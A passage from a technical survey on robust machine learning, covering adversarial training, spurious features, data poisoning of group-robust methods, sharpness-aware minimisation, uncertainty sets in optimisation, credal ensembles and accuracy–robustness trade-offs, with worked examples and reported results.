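A network with positive effective robustness can still do worse on the video test than an ordinary network that is more accurate on familiar images. If networks with 60% accuracy on familiar images typically get 45% on the video test, one that gets 51% has an effective robustness of 6 points. An ordinary network with 76% accuracy on familiar images may get 58% on the same test. Shi and colleagues also warn that the measure can mislead when networks have different training data. Some models trained on captioned images showed large gains, but these shrank when the comparison took account of accuracy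 on several familiar test sets.

Adversarial training can also make a network depend more on spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) explain this with linear regression in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. Suppose glucose and a mark left by one hospital's scanner always agree in the training data. Any split of the weight between them predicts equally well, so the dual-norm penalty on the weights determines the split.

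| Limit on the attack | Dual norm, all weight on glucose | Dual norm, weight split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean length | 1 | 0.71 |
| Largest single change | 1 | 1 |

If the limit is on the sum or the Euclidean length of the changes, splitting the weight between glucose and the scanner mark forces the attacker to spread a limited change over both features. Adversarial training therefore puts weight on the mark as well, and half of the score is meaningless at a hospital with another scanner. If the limit is on the largest single change, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so splitting the weight has no advantage. But if the mark's values are three times as large as the glucose values, a weight of one third on the mark contributes as much to the score as a weight of 1 on glucose. Training then moves all the weight to the mark, because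 this lowers the dual norm to 0.33.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained image networks on five benchmarks. These networks relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did, especially when training limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. They also found that a misleading clue can make a network harder to attack if the clue still holds in the test data. This casts doubt on the common view that networks are vulnerable to attack because they rely on such clues.

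In a follow-up, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found cases where adversarial perturbations reduce dependence on the clue. They trained one classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data, and trained a second classifier on the result. This procedure is easier to analyse than standard adversarial training, which gave similar results in their experiments. When they limited the size of each individual change, the perturbations made classifiers more robust to a change of population if the clue was right only moderately often. If the clue was nearly always right, the perturbations helped only when the genuine feature was easier to learn.

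A rough calculation suggests why. Let a feature's signal be its average value in the direction of the correct label, and let the attack lower every signal by 0.2.

| Feature | Signal before | Signal after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine feature | 1.0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Clue of equal strength, right 70% of the time | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Clue of half the strength, right 95% of the time | 0.45 | 0.25 | 44% |
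| Clue of three times the strength, right 95% of the time | 2.7 | 2.5 | 7% |

The attack removes a larger share of the signal from a weak or unreliable clue than from the genuine feature, so training on the perturbed data favours the genuine one. But a strong and nearly reliable clue loses very little signal, and the classifier depends on it more after training. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' result about scale. Wang and colleagues used only synthetic data with normally distributed features, however, so a hospital cannot yet use their conditions to determine which case it is in.

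Adversarial training has also helped on real data. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports one such result and cites earlier work that found improvements under several kinds of shift. These results may differ from those on the image benchmarks because the shifts change different features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes the related point that a tiny deliberate change can destroy the features that adversarial training discourages, but that these features may still survive blur, noise or a change of contrast. When they do, a network that has learned to ignore them loses useful information without gaining any protection against a new scanner.

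### Group-robust models under attack

There is much less evidence on the reverse question, whether models trained for group robustness withstand attacks, and most of it is indirect. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Kaya, 2025) studies poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data instead of altering inputs later. It looks at methods that work without group labels by guessing which training examples belong to a neglected minority and giving them more weight.

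Methods that amplify minority examples to improve group robustness also amplify poisoned examples, because they have trouble distinguishing the two. In one case, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to over 97%. Defences against poisoning remove minority examples along with the poisoned ones, which in one case lowered group robustness from 55% to 41%. Combining the two kinds of method did not resolve the conflict. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, a standard way of identifying minority examples cannot distinguish them from poisoned ones.

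This shows that a method can protect neglected patients and still give an attacker more influence over the model. It does not show that group-robust models are easier to fool with altered inputs at test time. Trusted group labels, as used in group DRO, would remove the need to guess which patients belong to a neglected group, but poisoned records inside a small group would still gain weight whenever the group's weight increased.

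## Uncertain parameters and sets of plausible models

A model's parameters can be uncertain in two ways. The hospital may know which weights it wants but end up using slightly different ones, because nurses round them or a faulty chip alters them. Or several sets of weights may fit the training data about equally well, so nobody knows which is right. Worst-case training can handle altered weights much as it handles altered readings. In the second case, the hospital can also keep several models and report how much they disagree.

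### Weights that change after training

The borderline patient from the start, with readings $(0.7,\ 0.2)$, scored 0.14 under the weights 1.4 and 0.8. If a device stores each weight to within 0.05, the score can fall by at most $0.05 \times (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.045$, and the patient stays flagged. Rounding the weights to whole numbers can lower the score by up to 0.45, which is enough to reverse the decision, as in the earlier example. Both bounds come from the dual-norm calculation with the weights and the readings swapped.

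Every patient faces the same altered weights, so there is one maximum for the whole training set instead of one for each patient:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta + v),$$

where $L$ is the average training loss.

The worst change in the weights can be far more damaging than a typical one. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) searched for the most harmful bits to flip in the stored weights of an image network. Flipping 13 bits out of 93 million cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 bits at random reduced it by less than one percentage point. A small ball around the weights does not cover such an attack, because flipping a weight's leading bit changes that weight by a large amount.

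### Sharpness-aware minimisation

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known method for this min-max problem. The method aims to improve predictions on new data, using the trained weights unchanged. Each update has four steps.

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on a batch with respect to the weights.
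2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, by adding $v = \rho\,g/\|g\|_2$.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights $\theta + v$.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the new gradient: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla L(\theta + v)$.

Step 2 finds the worst perturbation for a linear approximation of the loss, so it can miss the true worst case, just as the gradient search in adversarial training can. The second gradient roughly doubles the computation.

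Suppose a loss has two valleys, equal to $50\,\theta^2$ near $\theta = 0$ and $0.02 + 0.5\,(\theta - 5)^2$ near $\theta = 5$. Ordinary training favours the first valley because its lowest loss is zero. If $\theta$ can shift by up to 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.5 around the bottom of the first valley and 0.025 around the bottom of the second, so worst-case training favours the second, flatter valley.

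Foret and colleagues reported lower test error on several image tasks. A wide residual network's error fell from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error of a ResNet-50 network trained for 400 passes through the data fell from 22.3% to 20.9%.

### Perturbing inputs and weights together

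Adversarially trained networks overfit badly. Their robust accuracy on test images typically peaks partway through training and then declines, even as it keeps rising on the training images. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) address this by adding a weight perturbation to adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

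The method first searches for a harmful error in each input, using the current weights. It then holds those inputs fixed and shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss on them. The size of each layer's shift is a fixed fraction of the size of its weights, about 0.5% in the main experiments. Finally, the method computes the gradient at the shifted weights, updates the weights and removes the shift. An update with ten input steps needs eleven gradient calculations without the weight shift, so the extra one for the shift adds about 9%.

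Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and a 20-step search. With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy peaked at 52.8% but fell to 44.4% by the end. With weight perturbation, it peaked at 55.4% and ended at 54.7%. Weight perturbation therefore helps mainly by limiting the loss of robustness late in training. It adds only 2.6 points over standard training stopped at its best point.

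### Do flat minima generalise better?

The usual explanation for these gains is that flat minima generalise well. In *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed that a network at a flat minimum can be described more briefly because its weights need less precision, and that simpler models tend to predict better. Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2016) added experimental support in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, finding that large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy.

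A more direct argument treats the test loss as a slightly displaced copy of the training loss. In the example with two valleys, a displacement of 0.1 raises the loss far more at the bottom of the sharp valley than at the bottom of the flat one. Foret and colleagues make a version of this precise. Under some conditions, the expected loss on new data is, with high probability, at most

$$\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+v) \;+\; h\!\left(\frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{\rho^2}\right),$$

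where $h$ is an increasing function that also depends on the amount of data.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the main objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, the network $f(x) = a\max(0,\ wx)$ computes the same function with $a = 1$ and $w = 1$ as with $a = 100$ and $w = 0.01$. But lowering $w$ by 0.01 reduces the output by 1% in the first case and to zero in the second. The same predictions can therefore come from a flat minimum or an extremely sharp one, so sharpness at a fixed radius cannot by itself explain how well a network predicts.

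One reply is to measure perturbations relative to the weights. If every weight may change by 1%, the two networks above are equally sensitive. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses relative perturbations in training, and the layer-by-layer scaling of Wu and colleagues has a similar effect. Another reply is that ordinary training does not produce such extreme rescalings, so sharpness might still predict generalisation among the networks people actually train. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested over 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks, and those based on sharpness were among the best predictors.

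Later evidence is less favourable. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) studied larger networks, including transformers, using sharpness measures that account for rescaling. Sharpness did not predict generalisation well. It correlated mostly with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data from a different distribution.

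How people use the method is also hard to reconcile with the theory. The bound concerns one perturbation for the whole training set, but Foret and colleagues got better results when each small group of examples had its own perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) argue in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that these small groups are essential to the gains and that the bound does not explain why. The method's accuracy gains are well supported, but flatness is at best part of the reason for them.

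### Learned models as constraints

Uncertainty about a fitted model has more immediate consequences when an optimiser uses the model to make decisions. Suppose an aid agency wants the cheapest food basket that people will find palatable. No formula gives palatability, so the agency fits a model to survey data and requires the predicted palatability to be at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, using a simplified planning model for the World Food Programme. Because they simulated the opinions, they could check the true palatability of each basket.

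An optimiser tends to choose baskets that the model wrongly rates as palatable, because these are often cheap. The boosted-tree model had a mean squared error of 0.006 on held-out baskets but 0.250 on the baskets the optimiser chose. The second figure corresponds to a typical error of 0.5, which is half the scale. Requiring the chosen basket to be a weighted average of baskets in the data reduced the mean squared error to 0.017.

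That restriction keeps the optimiser near the data, but the fitted model may be wrong there too. Maragno and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the parameters from uncertainty about the type of model. For the parameters, they fit many models to random resamples of the data and require the constraint to hold for a chosen share of them. With 25 decision trees and a violation limit of 20%, at least 20 trees must predict a score of 0.5 or higher for the basket. With a limit of zero, all 25 must do so, which enforces the constraint in the worst case over the collection. To cover uncertainty about the type of model, the collection can include trees, linear models and neural networks.

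In the experiment, lowering the limit from 50% to zero raised true palatability by 11.3% and cost by 2.5%. Predicted palatability rose by 20.8%, so nearly half of the apparent improvement was not real. All 25 trees are trained on the same 1,000 baskets and can share the same error, so the limit is not a probability of failure.

Bertsimas and Margaritis (2023), in *Global Optimization*, put the fitted weights themselves in an uncertainty set. They replace difficult constraints in an optimisation problem with trained models, then allow each weight a relative error. For a linear model with weights $\beta$ and a decision $x$, the constraint becomes

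$$\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j(1+z_j)\,x_j \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } \|z\|_p \le \rho,$$

and the dual norm turns it into

$$\beta_0 + \beta^\top x - \rho\,\big\|(\beta_1x_1,\ \ldots,\ \beta_nx_n)\big\|_q \ge 0, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

A linear model with intercept $\beta_0 = -1$ and weights $(2,\ -1)$ gives a nominal value of 0.5 for the decision $(1,\ 0.5)$. If every weight can be off by 10%, the worst case is $0.5 - 0.1 \times (2 + 0.5) = 0.25$. Because the errors are relative, a zero weight stays at zero, so a decision tree that tests one feature at a time still does so when its weights change. The method covers linear models, trees and boosted trees, but not neural networks, which the same framework can use.

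Bertsimas and Margaritis tried radii of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and kept whichever gave the best final solution. On a collection of standard test problems, robustness improved the result in 11 cases and made no difference in 26. In many others it left the approximate problem with no solution. Choosing the radius this way gives no bound on how often the true constraint will fail.

### A guarantee from past errors

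Bertsimas and Boucher (2025), in *From Data to Uncertainty Sets*, do provide such a limit. They leave the weights alone and build the set around the model's prediction. If the model predicts $f(x)$ from the information $x$ available beforehand, the uncertain quantity $y$ may take any value whose loss is small enough:

$$U(x) = \{\,y : \ell(y,\, f(x)) \le \rho\,\}.$$

The decision must satisfy its constraint for every $y$ in this set. With squared error, the set is a ball around the prediction. If the model also predicts a variance for each quantity, the set becomes an ellipsoid that is wider along the quantities with larger predicted variance.

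To set the radius, the analyst computes the model's loss on $N$ cases not used in training and sorts the losses in ascending order. For a violation probability of at most $\alpha$, the radius is the loss in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Suppose a hospital predicts tomorrow's admissions from the weather and the day of the week. It has 99 past days not used in training and wants at most a 5% chance of having too few nurses, so the radius is the 95th smallest absolute error. If that error is 7 and the model predicts 40 admissions, the hospital plans for up to 47.

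The proof requires only that tomorrow's loss is drawn independently from the same distribution as the past losses. Apart from ties, tomorrow's loss is then equally likely to have any rank among all 100 losses, so it exceeds the 95th smallest past loss with a probability of 5%. Nine past cases are enough for a limit of 10%, whereas Bertsimas and Boucher calculate that an earlier method needed at least 240,000. But the probability also averages over which past cases were available for checking, and an unlucky selection of nine could make the radius much too small.

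This guarantee does not hold for the food basket. The number of nurses the hospital schedules does not affect tomorrow's admissions, but the model's error on the chosen basket depends on which basket the optimiser picks. The optimiser tends to choose baskets that the model overrates, so the errors on past baskets do not represent the error on the chosen one.

A tighter bound holds when there are several uncertain quantities whose errors are independent given $x$ and rarely extreme. It falls with the radius roughly like the ellipsoid's $e^{-\rho^2/2}$, after corrections for the model's prediction errors, and the quantity that the model predicts worst affects it most. In a simulated portfolio problem with five assets, 5,000 training cases and a 5% limit, the squared-error set needed a radius of 0.33 when the returns were nearly predictable, compared with 2.44 for the standard ellipsoid, which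 ignores $x$. When the returns were very noisy, the squared-error set needed 2.81, more than the standard ellipsoid's 2.49. The reduction in radius therefore depends on how well the model predicts, and a poor model gives no reduction.

### Three models, one patient

A hospital that cannot tell which of several models is right can use all of them. Suppose three models fit the training data equally well, and their estimates of a patient's probability of diabetes range from 0.2 to 0.8. With only two classes, this probability interval fully describes the credal set, the convex set of plausible probability distributions, because a convex set that contains 0.2 and 0.8 also contains every value between them.

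The table compares three ways of measuring disagreement. The width is the highest probability minus the lowest. The other two use entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is one bit at $p = 0.5$ and zero when the outcome is certain. The entropy difference is the highest entropy in the interval minus the lowest. Mutual information is the entropy of the three models' average prediction minus their average entropy, with the models taken as equally probable.

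| Patient | Three predictions | Interval | Width | Entropy difference | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | $[0.5,\ 0.5]$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | $[0.2,\ 0.8]$ | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | $[0.2,\ 0.8]$ | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | $[0.5,\ 1]$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 |

Patients A and B have the same average prediction, but the models' predictions agree for A and differ for B. Judged by these models alone, the remaining uncertainty for A is aleatoric. The interval does not distinguish B from C because it does not depend on the middle model's prediction.

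With three or more classes, intervals can allow class probabilities that no weighted average of the models produces. For example, if two models give $(0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.2)$ and $(0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.4)$, the intervals also allow $(0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$.

### Reporting uncertainty and acting on it

Calculating these numbers does not minimise a worst-case loss. For that, the hospital must assign costs to its errors. If a missed case costs 5 and a false alarm costs 1, the worst expected cost for patient B is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ if the hospital flags the patient and $5 \times 0.8 = 4$ if it does not, so the minimax decision is to flag. The decision would be the same for a patient to whom all three models assign a probability of exactly 0.2, since flagging then costs 0.8 and not flagging costs 1. The minimax rule therefore treats the two patients alike, although the models disagree strongly about patient B and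 agree about the other.

A classifier that abstains instead refers the patients with the most disagreement to a doctor. If disagreement is a good sign of error, this raises accuracy on the remaining patients, but it doesn't reduce the model's loss on any of them. The classifier also keeps patient A, on whom it will be wrong half the time. Abstaining becomes a worst-case decision only when someone assigns a loss to it. If a referral has a loss of 0.5, the minimax rule refers patient B.

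### Training an ensemble under different assumed shifts

Researchers usually obtain several networks by training the same one repeatedly from different random starting weights, which gives a deep ensemble. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that disagreement among such networks mostly reflects the randomness of training. Their method, CreDRO, gives each network a different assumption about how far the test population may differ from the training population.

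Each network trains only on the share $\delta$ of every batch with the highest losses, an approximation to the conditional value at risk. The shares are evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1. With five networks and batches of 128 images, the networks train on the hardest 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 images, so the last one trains in the ordinary way. For a new image, the lowest and highest probabilities for each class form the intervals, and the entropy difference measures epistemic uncertainty. Training five networks took about 5% longer than training an ordinary ensemble.

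In the main test, ensembles of 20 networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and then had to recognise images from other collections as unfamiliar. The score is the probability that an ensemble assigns higher uncertainty to a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than to a randomly chosen familiar one.

| Unfamiliar images | Deep ensemble | CreDRO |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.8% | 97.4% |
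| Places365 (scenes) | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 88.9% | 91.1% |

Part of the gain comes from using intervals rather than from the new training. An earlier method that builds intervals from an ordinary deep ensemble scored 91.6% on both Places365 and CIFAR-100, achieving more than half of the improvement in each case. The range of assumed shifts seems to matter little. When Wang and colleagues narrowed the shares from 0.5–1 to 0.9–1, the score for Places365 stayed at 91.6% with five networks, and the other scores changed by at most half a point. They attribute this stability to the mixture of shares in each ensemble. But if disagreement about the size of the shift were the main source of the gain, narrowing the range so much should have reduced the gain.

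Intervals do not always help an ordinary ensemble. Tolloso and Bacciu (2025), in *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, classify the nodes of graphs, such as papers in a citation network. On five of their six data sets, adding credal sets after training made epistemic uncertainty worse at detecting unfamiliar nodes. Neural networks that learned to output intervals did much better on several of the data sets, though even with these, aleatoric uncertainty was sometimes the better signal.

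Training on the hardest examples can favour mislabelled ones, so Wang and colleagues also tested the method after randomly changing 10% and 20% of the training labels. With five networks, CreDRO's score on SVHN fell from 96.6% to 92.2% with 10% of labels changed and 88.9% with 20%. With 20% changed, a version that picked training images at random scored 83.8%, so choosing the hard ones still helped. An earlier credal method did better on FMNIST, scoring 93.3% against CreDRO's 89.8%.

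The most relevant test for a hospital used tissue images from five medical centres. The networks trained on images from three centres that used one make of scanner, then classified images from two centres that used different makes. As CreDRO abstained on more of the high-uncertainty images, its accuracy on the rest rose, and its overall result was better than a deep ensemble's. The earlier credal method became less accurate as it abstained on more images. These tests check whether high uncertainty coincides with errors. CreDRO averages its networks' outputs to make a single prediction, and its training never minimises the worst-case loss of that average.

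### Sets and distributions compared

Comparisons of credal and Bayesian methods usually involve different networks, so it is hard to tell whether the representation of uncertainty caused the difference in results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, avoided this problem by computing both representations from the same predictions. They took four to ten predictions for each input, then gave them equal probability to form a distribution and turned them into intervals to form a credal set. They applied three measures of uncertainty to each representation on 14 benchmarks, with six kinds of predictive model and ten runs of each.

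Neither representation was consistently better. The table gives average scores for three of the benchmarks. The first two test how well models recognise unfamiliar images, and the third measures accuracy on the tissue images from new scanners, averaged over all rates of abstention.

| Measure | Representation | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Ships from other sources | Tissue, new scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
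| Mutual information | Distribution | 76.6% | 86.9% | 96.4% |
| Label-wise variance | Distribution | 76.9% | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Wasserstein distance | Distribution | 81.7% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Entropy difference | Set | 78.0% | 85.2% | 96.1% |
| Maximum mean imprecision | Set | 80.4% | 87.7% | 96.8% |
| Generalised Hartley | Set | 83.0% | 88.6% | 96.8% |

On SVHN, sets lead by more than six points when generalised Hartley is compared with mutual information, but distributions lead by nearly four when the Wasserstein measure is compared with the entropy difference. The best measures for the two representations are only 1.3 points apart. Across the benchmarks, generalised Hartley did best at recognising unfamiliar images, and the Wasserstein measure did best for abstention, where all the gaps were small.

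The two leading measures are closely related when there are only two classes. Generalised Hartley is the width of the interval, and the Wasserstein measure is the sum of each prediction's distance from the median. For three models, the two are always equal.

The entropy difference did worst on most benchmarks, and patient D illustrates why. The models agree that diabetes is at least as likely as not, yet the entropy difference is one bit, the same as for an interval from 0 to 1. CreDRO uses the entropy difference, and the deep ensemble in the earlier table used mutual information, which also did poorly here. CreDRO's lead might therefore be larger or smaller if both methods used better measures. Generalised Hartley is a natural candidate, but it needs a calculation for every subset of the classes. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but the number doubles with each further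 class.

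## How much ordinary accuracy is given up, and why

Protecting against the worst case can sacrifice very little. It reduced the value of Bertsimas and Sim's knapsack by 1.54%, and on tabular data robust classifiers were often slightly more accurate than ordinary ones. Image networks that withstand attacks usually lose more ordinary accuracy, but they are more accurate under attack. The loss is the difference in ordinary accuracy between a network trained in the usual way and the robust network.

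### What the best image networks lose

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack and lists a lower score if a stronger attack produces one. An ordinary network of a widely used design classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but none of them once an attacker can change every pixel by up to 8/255. A network of the same design, adversarially trained with 20 million computer-generated images, classifies 92.44% correctly without an attack, a loss of 2.3 percentage points, and 67.31% under attack.

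Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $q$ of inputs come from an attacker, overall accuracy is $(1-q)$ times the ordinary accuracy plus $q$ times the robust accuracy. The robust network has higher overall accuracy when $q$ exceeds $2.34/(2.34+67.31)$, or about 3.4%.

This comparison understates the accuracy given up, because much more accurate ordinary networks exist. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from the leaderboard with several ordinary alternatives, including the most accurate on record. The highest-ranked robust networks date from 2023 and 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the same ones first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in June 2026. But *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from vision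 transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The leaderboard does not include these results.

| Test | Best ordinary network | Robust network | Its ordinary accuracy | Its robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixels change by 8/255 | 99.50% | Leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | | Vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 99.50% | Leaderboard | 95.54% | 84.97% |
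| | | Vision transformer | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, pixels change by 8/255 | 96.08% | Leaderboard | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| | | Vision transformer | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, pixels change by 4/255 | 91.00% | Leaderboard | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The robust accuracy for ImageNet may be overstated, since stronger attacks have lowered the same method's scores on the other data sets. However, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported a robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

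Part of the difference in ordinary accuracy comes from the design of the networks. When Bunzel compared robust networks only with ordinary ones of exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the pixel limit, 4.0 with the Euclidean limit, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. (A larger figure for CIFAR-100, 17.5 points, includes substitute designs. It looks too high, because at least one baseline appears to be the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10.)

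The loss of ordinary accuracy also depends on the kind of protection. One small network from 2020 has a certified robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255, but its ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%. Protection against common corruptions such as noise and blur seems not to reduce ordinary accuracy. RobustBench lists a system with 92.78% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, against 73.46% for the ordinary network. The system is also more accurate than the ordinary network on clean images, at 96.56%.

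### A task where the cost is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each case has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

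With $p = 0.9$, 100 weak features and $\eta = 0.2$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 58% of the time. But the average of all 100 has mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation 0.1. Its mean is two standard deviations from zero, so it has the right sign 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.4 against the label moves the mean to $-0.2y$, and the accuracy falls to 2.3%.

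| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | After a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination of all the features | 98.8% | 6.7% |
| Strong feature alone | 90% | 90% |

A change of 0.4 cannot turn $+1$ into a negative number, so the attack does not alter predictions based on the strong feature alone. No classifier can have higher robust accuracy at this radius than one that uses only that feature, because an attacker can shift each weak feature by just 0.2 to give it a mean of zero for both labels, which leaves the strong feature as the only source of information.

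Theorem 2.1 in the paper makes the conflict general. If the attacker can change each feature by at least $2\eta$, any classifier with an ordinary error rate of at most $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.9$, this bound is $9\delta$. A classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 45% robust accuracy, and one with 98.8% ordinary accuracy has at most 11%.

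Later papers disagree about the scope of this theorem. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, describe it as covering linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier, and its proof does not use linearity. Let $e_r$ be the classifier's error rate on cases whose strong feature is right, and $e_w$ its error rate on cases whose strong feature is wrong, averaged over the two labels. Its ordinary error rate is $p\,e_r + (1-p)\,e_w$.

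The attack gives positive cases the weak features of negative ones, and the reverse. An attacked positive case with the right strong feature therefore looks just like an ordinary negative case with the wrong one. The classifier gets the first kind right only as often as it gets the second kind wrong. The same swap applies to the remaining cases, so the accuracy under attack is

$$p\,e_w + (1-p)\,e_r \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(p\,e_r + (1-p)\,e_w\big),$$

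where the inequality holds because $p$ is at least one half.

Theorem 2.2 covers linear classifiers trained as support vector machines. When the weak features are somewhat stronger than in this example, ordinary training gives over 99% ordinary accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training uses only the strong feature. This happens because the attacker can shift a linear classifier's score in proportion to the dual norm of its weights. In the example, each unit of weight on a weak feature moves the average score 0.2 in the right direction but lets the attacker move it back by 0.4.

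### Different best classifiers

The example supports one explanation of the cost on real data, that the most accurate classifier and the most robust one differ even when data are unlimited. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives a formula for the difference in a more natural setting. The two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best ordinary classifier is linear, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Against errors of Euclidean length up to $\rho$, the best weights are

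$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau \text{ solves}\quad \tau\,\big\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\big\|_2 = \rho.$$

The robust classifier behaves as if every feature had an extra variance of $\tau$. This matters most for features that are very precise but have a small mean. Suppose there are two independent features, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. The best ordinary weights are $(1,\ 30)$, which give 99.9% ordinary accuracy but only 26% under an attack of radius 0.4. The formula gives $\tau \approx 0.38$ and weights of about $(0.73,\ 0.78)$, which have 91% ordinary accuracy and 77% accuracy under the same attack.

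If all the features are independent and have the same variance, both sets of weights point in the direction of $\mu$ and robustness doesn't reduce accuracy. The reduction therefore depends on the distribution, and neither result shows that it is unavoidable for photographs. People seem to recognise photographs both accurately and robustly, which suggests that a classifier could too. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may depend on fragile features and lose accuracy without them.

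Their experiment with a linear classifier for handwritten fives and sevens supports this account of fragile features, though digits are a much simpler case than photographs. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels very weakly connected to the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose connection fell below a certain strength. Ordinary training on only the most strongly connected pixels produced a classifier more robust than the adversarially trained one.

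### Too little data

Another explanation is that an accurate and robust classifier exists but takes more data to find. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known proof. As Tsipras and colleagues summarise it, robust accuracy can require more examples than ordinary accuracy, by a factor that grows with the number of features. With unlimited data, a classifier for the same task can be both accurate and robust.

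To see how this can happen, suppose there are 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 10. Each feature's mean is either $+1$ or $-1$ in positive cases and has the opposite sign in negative cases. The learner does not know the sign of each feature's mean. It multiplies the negative training examples by $-1$ and uses the average of all the examples as its weights. The attacker can change each feature by 0.5.

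| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

With ten examples, most of each weight is sampling noise. On ordinary inputs, this noise largely cancels out across the features. An attacker can exploit every weight, whether it reflects noise or a real difference, because the damage is 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

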